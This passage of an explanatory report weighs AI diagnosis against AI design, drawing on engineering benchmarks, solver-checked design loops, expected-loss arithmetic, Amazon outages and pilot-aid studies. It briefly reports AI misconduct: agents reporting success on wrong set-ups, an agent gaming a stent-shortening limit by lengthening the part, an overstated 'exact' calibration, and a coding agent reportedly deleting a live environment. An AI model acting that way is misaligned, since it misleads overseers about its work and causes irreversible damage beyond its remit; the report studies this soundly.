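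Revising a single model had a similar effect. An early version of the AI-assisted model for the line-following robot produced 43 Pareto-optimal designs. Later versions added drag at the robot's rear contact point, used more cautious values for some constants and incorporated observations of physical behaviour. Under the final version, none of the 43 designs was still Pareto-optimal. Nineteen broke a constraint, and the other 24 were feasible but worse than designs the solver had since found.

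The solver worked correctly each time, but its guarantee covers only the written model, and the robot may behave differently. Writing the model down lets an engineer find the 0.8, ask where it came from and replace it with a measurement. In a direct design, the choice of battery depends on the same assumption, but the assumption isn't written down.

### Why many constraints are hard to meet together

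A designer can be right about almost every constraint and still produce a design that fails. Suppose each constraint holds with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all n of them hold is:

P(all hold) = 0.99ⁿ

This gives a 71% chance of meeting all 34 of the quadcopter's constraints and a 54% chance of meeting all 61 of the line-following robot's. To have a 95% chance of meeting all 61, the designer would need to meet each one 99.92% of the time.

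This is only an illustration, because real constraints are not independent. A bigger battery stores more energy, but it costs more and adds weight, which raises the power needed to hover. If violations tend to occur in the same designs, more designs will be free of them than the formula predicts, up to 99%. If they tend to occur in different designs, the share without violations could fall as low as 66% for 34 constraints and 39% for 61. Links between constraints also make repairs harder, since fixing one violation can cause another.

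Current AI systems show a similar gap between meeting most constraints and meeting all of them. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on professional engineering tasks, many of which had about 30 constraints. On the tasks that combined constraints with a measure of design quality, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 91% of the constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard constraint (those concerning safety and feasibility).

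If each of 30 constraints held independently 91% of the time, all 30 would hold in only 6% of designs. The actual figure is higher, partly because it counts only the hard constraints and probably also because violations cluster in the same items. Even so, an engineer who knows only that a design meets 91% of its constraints knows little about whether anyone could build it.

### Designs that a solver checks

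The best results for AI design come from loops in which a solver tests every proposal. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (August 2026), Yu, Tao and colleagues used such a loop to design the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine.

In their system, a language model turns written requirements into a specification and selects the next program to run. One optimiser shapes the structure by moving material from lightly loaded regions to heavily loaded ones. The system scales the shape up to suit the turbine, and a second optimiser adjusts the dimensions while a simulator computes the effects of wind and waves. If a simulation aborts or a stress exceeds its limit, the system changes the settings or the design and repeats the step.

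The AI-generated design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, against 278 for TuQiang, a 20-megawatt floating foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. It would cost 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, against 19,800 for TuQiang. Both figures are 8.1% lower, so the cost saving may simply follow from the steel saving. In simulation, the design also stayed within its limits for strength, fatigue and mooring loads.

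The China Classification Society, which reviews ships and offshore structures against technical rules, gave the design an Approval in Principle after three rounds of questions from its experts and some refinement. The approval is much stronger evidence than a score from the system's own checks, because outside specialists examined the documents.

However, the approval covers only the concept. People still have to do the detailed design and plan the construction, and the system handles manufacturing limits only approximately. Assessing breaking waves and similar extremes would also require physical tests or simulations that take a great deal of computing. Yu and colleagues submitted only their highest-scoring candidate, so nobody knows how often the system's designs would pass. The system's scoring method also used data from 11 existing projects, including TuQiang itself, so it had a reference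 point that TuQiang's designers lacked.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in a study that also appeared in August, built a similar loop for designing structures to a building code. Their study provides better evidence of what the loop itself adds, because they ran the same language model, DeepSeek V4, with and without it on 44 small problems involving beams, trusses and frames.

The language model proposes dimensions and materials, and a solver computes the stresses and deflections. A checker then compares these with limits from the building code. If the design breaks a limit, the checker returns how far the design exceeds it and what kind of change to make. For example, if a beam bends 21% too much, the change is to make it deeper or use a stronger grade of material. This cycle can repeat for ten rounds. A second loop then tries to improve designs that already comply.

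| Arrangement | Runs that met the code checks | Average material used |
|---|---|---|
| One request to the language model | 56.8% | 1.423 m³ |
| One agent with tools | 56.8% | 1.423 m³ |
| Five agents without the loops | 56.8% | 1.423 m³ |
| Five agents with the loops | 98.6% | 1.341 m³ |

Adding tools and more agents made no difference until the system used the checker's findings to revise the design. Compliance then rose from 0% to 100% for trusses and from 0% to 93.3% for frames. These revisions also trimmed designs that were stronger than necessary, so the average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7.

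About six of the 440 runs with the loops still failed, all of them on frames. The fault was in the layout of the beams and columns, which the system could not change. It could only resize members or change their material, and no such change brought the frame within its limits. The system then stopped, marked the design as failed, listed the remaining violations without proposing a fix, and left the decision to the engineer.

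The 98.6% should be interpreted cautiously because the same checker guided the designs and graded them. The checker tests limits such as deflection, stress and slenderness, which are a small part of a building code. All the structures were flat and simple, and the study had no designs by human engineers for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well as DeepSeek V4 on five of the problems. This suggests that the checker matters more than the choice of language model, but five problems are too few to establish that.

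Newer models can use a loop for harder work. In November 2026, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign (*AI agents can redesign engineering parts*). A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A balloon expands it inside the vessel, and the strain concentrates in the bends of the mesh. GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the computer-aided design (CAD) model and run up to 15 simulations, each of which took about two hours.

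GPT-6 Astra reduced the stent's strain measure by 32%. With the same budget, Tosca, an industrial shape-optimisation program, achieved 10% before it stopped improving. To test whether GPT-6 Astra was using the simulation results or only its general knowledge of stents, the researchers shuffled the strain readings among the bends. The agent then predicted the highest strain in the wrong places and, later in the design process, stopped targeting the bends that were under the most strain. Its detailed corrections therefore depended on the simulation results, although its first ideas came from prior knowledge.

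The agent ran on the stent only twice. It started from an openly published research design, so a commercial stent might leave less room for improvement. Starostina and colleagues add that an expert might get better results from Tosca with a different set-up. People also chose the objective, the limits and the values that the agent could change.

To save time, the simulation left out crimping, the step in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. The researchers later put an earlier GPT-6 Astra design through a fuller simulation that included crimping. Its bends were still 14% less strained than the original's, and its worst spot had 63% less damage. But it needed about 16% more force to crimp, and some of its tips touched when it was fully squeezed. The agent's instructions had not set limits on crimping force or on contact between the tips.

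### Results on design benchmarks

Each of these demonstrations covers a narrow range of objects, and a reported success rate may mean less than it seems to. *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% success for agents that simulated more than 400 drone wing configurations. Success meant that the software ran without failures or human help, which doesn't show that any of the wings were good.

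Benchmarks give a broader picture because they grade many different designs by fixed rules. Their results go out of date quickly, so the model and the date matter as much as the score.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 101 design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures and control systems. Because a design task has many acceptable answers, the paper's benchmark, EngDesign, mostly grades answers by simulation instead of comparing them with a reference answer. Han and colleagues set 85 tasks that are closer to office practice. The tasks come with an average of 61 project files each, including outdated revisions, and the agent has to produce the memos, schedules or drawings that a client would receive. In one task, it must run cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets without a collision.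 *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks on devices that control light, such as one that separates wavelengths into different channels.

| Benchmark | Date | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | September 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Passed 34% of tasks on average |
| Han and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average score of 50.6% |
| Momeni and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Passed 5 of 26 tasks (19%) |

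The pass rate has fallen because the tasks have become much harder, not because AI has become worse at design. Han and colleagues report that older benchmarks leave little room for improvement. On Frontier-Eng, for example, the best agent beats the baseline on 97.9% of the tasks. The models tested on EngDesign are several generations old, so their failure on every analog circuit task is mainly of historical interest.

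The 50.6% is an average score, so it doesn't mean that half the designs were acceptable. For 37 of the 85 tasks, Han and colleagues score each item like this:

score = 0.4 × share of constraints met + 0.6 × gate × quality

The gate is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 if it breaks any. The quality term measures things such as how close the design's cost is to the lowest possible for a compliant design. On many tasks, a plain design that meets every constraint but doesn't try to save money gets a quality of 0, and so a score of 40%, though an engineer might happily accept it. The researchers also revised many of the tasks until an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored below a set level, so low scores are partly a result of how they chose the tasks.

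GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended optical device tasks, meaning each design satisfied the rules for layout, wiring, heat and manufacture. Only two also came within 5% of every performance target. The experts who wrote the tasks had confirmed that a valid design exists for each, but a valid design need not meet the targets, so the benchmark does not show how many of the 16 a human engineer would pass.

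More time helps some agents a little. When Momeni and colleagues gave a weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, four hours instead of two and let it run 60 tests instead of 40, the number of valid designs rose from three to six out of 16. Agents also struggle with tasks that require them to coordinate several applications. They rarely completed such tasks in *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark from September that uses professional engineering software.

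### What better models can fix

Some of these failures should become rarer as models improve. On Han and colleagues' tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.2% and the later Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2%. On the open-ended optical tasks, the systems tested each produced between 2 and 16 valid designs.

The individual mistakes often look fixable too. In two runs, the agents made mistakes despite having the information they needed. GLM 5.3 Flash noticed a wrong sign in its control settings and calculated the correction, but kept using the old version. Gemini 4 Argon calibrated heaters one at a time and described the result as exact, although neighbouring heaters affect each other.

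Models can also go wrong when they set up the simulation. Starostina and colleagues asked six language models to do this for a simple bar whose best design was already known. Five produced a working study in most of their attempts. The weakest accepted set-ups that ran properly but measured the wrong quantity, and then reported success. A loop built on such a set-up would pass every check while improving the wrong quantity.

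Other failures occur because nobody gave the model the information it needed. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that friction and losses in a robot's drivetrain may have to be measured. A language model can produce the right equation and still lack a value it needs. Other examples of missing information are the unlisted continuous power of the quadcopter motors and the force needed to crimp the stent.

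Sometimes a requirement is badly worded. A stent becomes shorter as it expands, and designers want to limit this. If the limit is a percentage of the stent's length, a designer can meet it by making the stent longer. GPT-6 Astra did this in two of the three answers where it had the information that the part was a stent. The researchers had to set the limit in millimetres to rule this out.

Song (2026), in *Engineering as Code*, argues that missing information of this kind is the main obstacle to AI in physical engineering, more than the models' limited ability. A three-dimensional building model records where a pipe and a wall are, but not whether the pipe is meant to go through the wall, so collision-checking software flags intended crossings along with real mistakes. Song proposes a written language in which designers declare such relationships so that a program can check them during design.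 A prototype checked 64 rules for a rack of telecoms equipment in less than 200 milliseconds.

The proposal would make some errors easier to catch, but the claim about the main obstacle is too strong. In the tests by Han and colleagues, every model worked from the same files, yet scores ranged from under 7% to 50.6%, so a model's ability clearly matters a great deal when the information is available.

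Benchmarks are much less informative about what happens when a model lacks information it needs, because each task is checked to be solvable and comes with the material needed to solve it. A model could score 100% on all of them and still order a chiller that does not fit through the plant-room door, because no file gave the door's width.

A better model could ask for the width. Luo and colleagues instruct their system to ask about vague requests instead of guessing, and to list any contradictions for the user to resolve. They tested it on 33 difficult inputs, including vague, contradictory and incomplete requests. Three failed at first, but all passed after some corrections. Future models may become very good at asking the right questions.

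Questions work less well for things the client does not know or has not thought to mention. The facilities manager of the office building may not know that a tenant runs a server room all weekend. An engineer can miss the server room too, but will hear its fans if they visit on a Saturday.

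## Success rates, costs of error and checks compared

The diagnosis studies and the design studies used different tasks, models and grading rules, so their success rates do not show which job AI does better. Software operations allow a closer comparison. When a web service fails, the same AI agent can look for the cause and then repair the running system, and researchers can grade both steps.

### The same failures, diagnosed and repaired

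*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 90 such failures, each in a live application made of many small services, such as a hotel booking site. The researchers break something on purpose, for example by entering a wrong network port, removing a setting or making a disk return errors. The agent can search measurements and logs and change the system. It first submits a diagnosis in words, then repairs the system and reports that it has finished. Nobody tells it whether the diagnosis was right.

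A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what it was and which parts it affected. The agent normally needs seven out of nine to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, this grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. Conventional software grades the repair by checking whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

The researchers tested three agents: Stratus, which is built for software operations, and Claude Code and Codex, which are mainly programming tools. Each agent attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as a network delay or the restart of an unrelated service. The table shows the results without noise, followed by those with noise in brackets.

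| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |

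Diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. In the quiet system, only Codex repaired fewer failures than it diagnosed. With noise, all four combinations repaired more than they diagnosed.

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every combination by 2 to 11 percentage points. It hardly affected repair rates, except that of Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell by 17 points. Clark and colleagues found that the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and noise gave them more anomalies to choose from. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the harmless disturbance the agent was pursuing.

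These repair figures probably overstate how well AI would do at design. The researchers created most of the failures by altering a system that had worked, so a correct repair often just restores a setting. An engineer who chooses a new chiller has no earlier state to restore. Repair is also graded differently from diagnosis, since an agent can get a service running again without being able to answer seven of the nine questions about what went wrong.

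The agents did much worse on 13 problems with kinds of failure that older benchmarks lacked. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure correctly in 60.8% of runs on problems taken from older benchmarks, but in only 28.2% on the new kinds. For Codex the share fell from 57.8% to 15.4%, and for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7% to 17.9%. Diagnosis declined more than repair. Claude Code diagnosed 38.5% of the new failures correctly, compared with 74.5% of the older ones, but it repaired 74.4% of the new failures, a slightly higher share than of the older ones. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and Claude Code did better on them with noise than without, probably by chance.

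In one of the new problems, a failing disk kept databases from reading their files. In nine runs without noise, no agent identified the disk as the cause. The agents blamed the software for handling the errors badly, or users for sending too many requests. An engineer who trusted them would have rewritten sound software instead of replacing the disk.

### Repairs that work without a correct diagnosis

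How much did a correct diagnosis help with the repair? Across the agents, with and without noise, repair succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. The overall repair rate combines the two cases:

repair rate = P(correct diagnosis) × P(repair | correct diagnosis) + P(wrong diagnosis) × P(repair | wrong diagnosis)

For Claude Code without noise, the overall repair rate is 0.726 × 0.836 + 0.274 × 0.541, or about 0.61 from correct diagnoses plus 0.15 from wrong ones. So roughly one in five of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. The same calculation for the other combinations gives shares between 16% and 36%.

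Each agent's repair rate was 25 to 46 points lower after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one. Clark and colleagues conclude that diagnosis helps to guide repair. It probably does, but the effect is smaller than this gap because some failures are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

Repairs succeeded after wrong diagnoses for two main reasons. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual cure without understanding the cause. Others saw that the failure persisted, dropped their first explanation and tried another. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Each failed attempt in effect tested the diagnosis. This works when attempts require few resources and the agent can undo them, as Stratus can, but it is impractical for decisions such as which chiller to install in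 a building.

A familiar fix can also hide the fault. In ITBench, an older benchmark, a simple program that kept restarting services could clear the alerts in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defects. Clark and colleagues therefore check the state of the live system instead of the alerts. A restart may still be the right decision in the middle of the night if customers cannot pay, as long as someone looks for the defect afterwards. In the office building, a technician could similarly close the manual shut-off valve on the leaking coil in October. This would stop the waste and clear the flag, but that part of the building would have no cooling in May, and the technician may have left by then.

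Repair looks harder when it has to be complete. *SecRespond* (July 2026), a benchmark, tests how AI agents respond after an attacker has broken into a computer system. Across 23 language models, the agents reliably found the problems that an alert pointed to, but they struggled to investigate beyond the alert and to plan a complete remedy. A partial repair to an online shop may let customers buy things again, but if an attacker has left two ways back into a system and the agent removes only one, the attacker can still return.

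### Scores of newer models

The models in the SREGym tests are several releases old, and more recent scores are available only for diagnosis. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives agents saved records of incidents from ITBench and asks them to name the components responsible. When it launched this test in May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 47%, for Claude Opus 4.7. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%.

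The test penalises an agent for naming components that had nothing to do with the failure, even if it also names the faulty one, so a score of 56.2% does not mean that 56.2% of the diagnoses were right. This scoring is sensible for an engineer who has to inspect each component named. The agents also work from saved records, so they cannot test a possible cause by changing something and watching the result.

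Results are lower when the agent starts with little information. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, gave five leading models 1,079 tasks in a simulated online shop with 19 services. On tasks of medium difficulty, the best model found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, where the only clue was a vague report such as "users are reporting site issues", it did so in 10%. Without the shop's source code, the models scored 9 to 16 points lower. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of incidents. Traversal, which developed the benchmark with two universities, sells its own diagnostic software and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short.

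These scores weaken the argument that AI should be limited to diagnosis because it can already diagnose reliably. A good case for the limit would have to rest on how serious the errors are and how easily people can catch them.

### What each error costs

Srivastava and Sah, two researchers who study the risks of automation, break the expected loss from an AI system into three factors. In simplified notation, the formula in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) is:

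expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average damage when harm occurs

The expected loss from an AI's design depends on the probability that the design is wrong, the chance that review misses the mistake, and the damage the faulty design does in service. An owner can reduce this loss by improving the AI or the review.

The derivation assumes that harm occurs only when someone carries out a wrong output. This assumption fits a bad design, but it leaves out the damage from inaction after a missed fault and the time spent inspecting a false flag. A comparison of diagnosis and design has to add both.

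All the figures in the next table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that 10% of the AI's proposals are wrong and that a reviewer misses one in five of the wrong ones. The 68% is the share of flags that were false in the earlier fleet of air handling units.

| Error | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| False flag on a valve | 0.68 × $400 for an inspection | $272 per flag |
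| Wrong control sequence | 0.10 × 0.20 × $3,000 | $60 per proposal |
| Wrong chiller | 0.10 × 0.20 × $500,000 | $10,000 per proposal |
| Missed valve leak | 0.10 × $24,000 of wasted energy | $2,400 per leaking valve |
| Missed corrosion in a pipe above a server room | 0.10 × 0.30 × $400,000 | $12,000 per corroded pipe |

The wrong chiller costs about 37 times as much as the false flag, but the wrong control sequence costs less than a quarter as much as the false flag, because an operator can reload the old sequence in a few minutes. People who call design riskier than diagnosis usually have the first comparison in mind.

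The last two rows cover the 10% of faults that the tool fails to flag. A missed valve leak wastes $8,000 a year for three years before someone finds it by other means. A missed corroded pipe has a 30% chance of bursting before anyone notices, which would flood the tenant's computers. Missing the pipe is therefore worse than the bad chiller proposal, even though the AI's only error was failing to flag a fault.

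The total cost of errors also depends on how often they occur. At $400 each, the 95 false flags from that fleet cost $38,000, more than the expected loss from three chiller proposals. A company that replaces a chiller once every five years may lose more to false flags than to bad designs, even though each false flag is minor.

### When the order flips

Much of the difference between the control sequence and the chiller comes from reversibility. The damage from a wrong change depends on how long it lasts and what it costs to undo:

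damage = loss per day × days until someone corrects it + cost of undoing it

If the wrong control sequence lets the top floor overheat, the tenants complain at once. The problem costs $1,000 a day for two days, and a controls engineer charges $1,000 to restore the old sequence, which gives the $3,000 in the table. If the sequence instead keeps everyone comfortable but wastes $100 of electricity a day, and nobody notices for two years, the loss is $100 × 730 + $1,000, or $74,000. The expected loss per proposal then rises from $60 to $1,480. The second mistake costs a tenth as much per day and the same to undo, but the total is far higher because it goes unnoticed for so long.

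Srivastava and Sah measure automation by rating how much a system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. They use the highest of the three ratings, so a system that needs human approval for every action can still count as highly automated if people are slow to detect its failures. They also expect more automation to raise losses faster where failures are irreversible, as in robotic surgery, than where people can correct errors afterwards.

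Srivastava and Sah's main example is the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012 the firm installed new trading software, and a configuration error reactivated old code. The program lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The software was not a language model, but the case shows that a change that is easy to switch off can still do lasting damage. From assumed probabilities, Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger human control would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. They also infer a 98% chance of failure from the size of the loss, but one accident is not enough to estimate how likely it was.

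So far, the calculation compares an AI's design errors with making no errors at all, but engineers get designs wrong too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer who starts from the diagnosis gets 5% of designs wrong, and the reviewer still misses one in five. Then 1% of the engineer's designs go into service with a mistake, compared with 2% of the AI's. If an AI proposal saves $2,000 of the engineer's time, it is the cheaper option when:

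0.01 × damage < $2,000, so damage < $200,000

On these numbers, the owner should let the AI propose the control sequence, where a mistake costs $3,000, but leave the chiller, where a mistake costs $500,000, to an engineer. The threshold depends on the assumed error rates. If the AI made mistakes as rarely as the engineer, its proposals would be cheaper however large the damage. If reviewers missed two in five of the AI's mistakes instead of one in five, because a finished proposal looked convincing, 4% of its proposals would go into service with a mistake and the threshold would fall to about $67,000.

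Waiting for an engineer costs money too. If the leaking valve wastes $8,000 a year and the only qualified engineer is busy for six months, the delay alone costs $4,000. The wait isn't worth it if it avoids only a $60 expected loss from a change the operator can reverse.

### Outages at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed several times. During one outage, customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a different outage, on March 2, customers saw the wrong delivery times. That outage reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*).

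Reporters linked the outages to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had removed the phrase before staff met to discuss it. Other reports described tighter controls, including 90 days of stricter review for critical code and a rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. A senior vice president called the approach "controlled friction".

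Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than it should have. Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

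An earlier incident is closer to a change made by AI. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was disrupted. The Stack, a technology publication, reports that the Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, blamed Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro for putting a change into the live system. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the change was to "delete and recreate the environment".

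Amazon attributes that disruption to user error. The disruption affected one service, for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer enquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident involving AI, but Amazon says that report is entirely false.

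The two accounts of December differ more on blame than on what happened. An agent can choose a destructive step, and a badly configured role can allow it. In the expected-loss formula, the agent's choice affects the probability of failure, while the role and the missing review affect the probability that a failure causes harm. Amazon's new safeguard reduces the second probability and would help even if Kiro made as many mistakes as before. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same disruption, but a person might have hesitated before deleting a live environment, so broad permissions may be more dangerous when an agent has them.

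The March incident suggests that AI can contribute to harm even when it only advises. By Amazon's account, a person made the change, and the harm came from bad information. Keeping the AI from acting would not have helped, but showing the engineer the age of the wiki page might have. Amazon still relies on AI for programming. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company's revised guidelines for engineers put more weight on results for customers than on how much AI the engineers use.

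### Testing a diagnosis and testing a design

Amazon's peer review relies on a colleague to recognise mistakes, which is easier if the colleague can test what the AI has produced.

An engineer can usually test a diagnosis on the system, as with the pump test for the leaking valve. A design is harder to test because it has to work in future conditions. A new chiller, for example, has to cope with future heatwaves and with tenants who have not moved in yet. A solver can simulate a heatwave, as in the solver-checked designs described earlier, but it cannot check the design against a requirement that nobody mentioned.

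The contrast has exceptions. Some diagnoses are hard to test because the evidence is gone, for example after someone restarts a crashed service or demolishes a cracked wall. And engineers can test some designs in minutes. Programmers, for example, write automated tests that run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An AI-written repair that passes them all may seem safe to accept.

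In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (April 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues examined how far such tests can be trusted. They studied 495 reported problems in six software projects. They used old code reviews, in which developers comment on each other's changes, to extract 1,787 design constraints that applied to these problems. For example, a constraint might require a function to pass errors on to the code that called it instead of handling them itself. AI agents then wrote fixes, and a language model judged whether each fix respected the constraints.

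On the easier of two sets of problems, 70% to 76% of the AI-written fixes passed their tests, but fewer than half of those also met all the relevant design constraints. In most comparisons, Yu and colleagues found no significant link between passing the tests and meeting the constraints. A reviewer who sees that a fix has passed its tests therefore learns very little about whether it suits the project.

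When the researchers gave the agents written guidance on the constraints for each problem, the violation rate fell by at most 6.35 points and stayed above 30%, so missing information explained only part of the violations.

A fix can pass its tests and still be wrong, as happened with a bug in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Database searches were returning duplicate results, so a developer added distinct(), a command that removes duplicates. The fix passed every test, but others later found that it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, a popular database, and withdrew it. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until developers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the same bug to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, its fix also used distinct() and passed every test.

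The first developer made the same mistake, so the example shows that tests can miss a design fault whoever wrote the code, not that people are better at this than AI. The study's figures also depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a violation, and developers often disagree about good design. Still, the pass rate was above 70%, while fewer than half of the passing fixes complied fully. That gap is large, and disagreements about design are unlikely to explain all of it.

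### Specifications and proofs

The case for stopping at diagnosis is weaker when someone can state exactly what the design must do. An example is porting a program, which means rewriting it in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. With one engineer supervising, Claude ported the original's approximately 535,000 lines in 11 days.

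When a program is ported, the old version serves as an unusually complete specification. Anyone who doubts a part of the new version can run both on the same input and compare the results. If the results differ, the new version is probably wrong, and an agent can use the difference to correct it. If Claude had only explained what was wrong with the Zig version and left the rewriting to people, the work would have taken far longer, with no obvious gain in safety.

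Comparison with the old program covers only the inputs that someone tries, and it counts the old program's mistakes as correct. It also can't show whether moving to Rust was a good idea. That was a design choice, which tests can't settle because it depends on matters such as who will maintain the program and what they know.

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale", Anthropic (October 2026) reports that Claude, in a joint project with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found. A conventional program checks every step of such a proof, so an engineer can accept it without trusting Claude or following its reasoning. People rarely wrote such proofs before because they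 took so much labour. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Here Claude diagnosed faults, designed remedies and supplied strong evidence about the results. If a rule had limited it to diagnosis, people would have had to patch the bugs by hand, and their patches might have had no proof. Amazon is doing similar work. In December, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) described a technique that combines AI with automated mathematical reasoning to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software.

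A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. In one of Anthropic's examples, a proof about a library for RISC-V chips shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or show that the library computes what its users want. An engineer no longer needs to check the proof line by line, but still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the one that matters. In the Django case, a correct proof that distinct() removes duplicates on one database would still have missed the problem with PostgreSQL.

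A proof reduces the chance that a mistake gets through to almost zero, but only for mistakes that would violate the proved statement. A strong check can therefore make up for poor reversibility, because even a design that nobody can undo has a small expected loss if a mistake has almost no chance of reaching service.

Parts of the office building could benefit from this. The new control sequence is software, so a proof could show that it never runs the pumps while every cooling valve is commanded shut. The operator could also reload the old sequence if the new one worked badly. There is little reason to stop an AI from drafting it, provided someone asks how the tenants use the building at weekends. A proof for the chiller would have to show that it is large enough for the next twenty years, and nobody can define that exactly without knowing who will rent the building.

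## How people use a finding and how they use a ready-made proposal

The argument for leaving the chiller to an engineer depended partly on an invented figure for how many of the AI's mistakes a reviewer would miss. Psychologists have tested the related idea that wrong advice does more harm when a machine recommends an action than when it only identifies a problem. In most of their experiments, pilots, plant operators or students worked in a simulator, and at some point the machine gave wrong advice or stopped working.

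### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), and pilots have to respond differently to each. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder compared two aids for pilots in this situation. Their 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches to a runway. Nine had no aid, and nine had a status display, which showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot. The other nine had a command display, which gave instructions for responding.

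Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe the set-up in more detail in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time. The simulator shook as an iced aircraft would, so pilots could feel symptoms that contradicted a wrong display.

Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. Without an aid, pilots stalled (lost lift because the wing or tail no longer held the airflow) 30% of the time. With accurate information the rate fell to 18%, and with inaccurate information it rose to 89%. If these rates hold across all the approaches, the overall stall rate with an aid was:

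0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%

So on average, the pilots would have been safer without the aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time for them to be equally safe with it.

The stall rates combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm with the command display than with the status display, and more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They concluded that a status display may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Limiting the machine to a finding reduced the harm but did not eliminate it, because pilots still did worse with a wrong status display than with no aid.

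Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, add that the choice depends on the situation. A command display may be better when a pilot must react at once, even if it is sometimes wrong, while a status display may be better when there is time to think or a wrong action would be very serious. Replacing a chiller allows weeks of thought and a mistake is expensive, so this reasoning favours giving the engineer a diagnosis. An engineer who has to restore a failed payment system at night may be better off with an instruction.

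### Where the claim about action selection comes from

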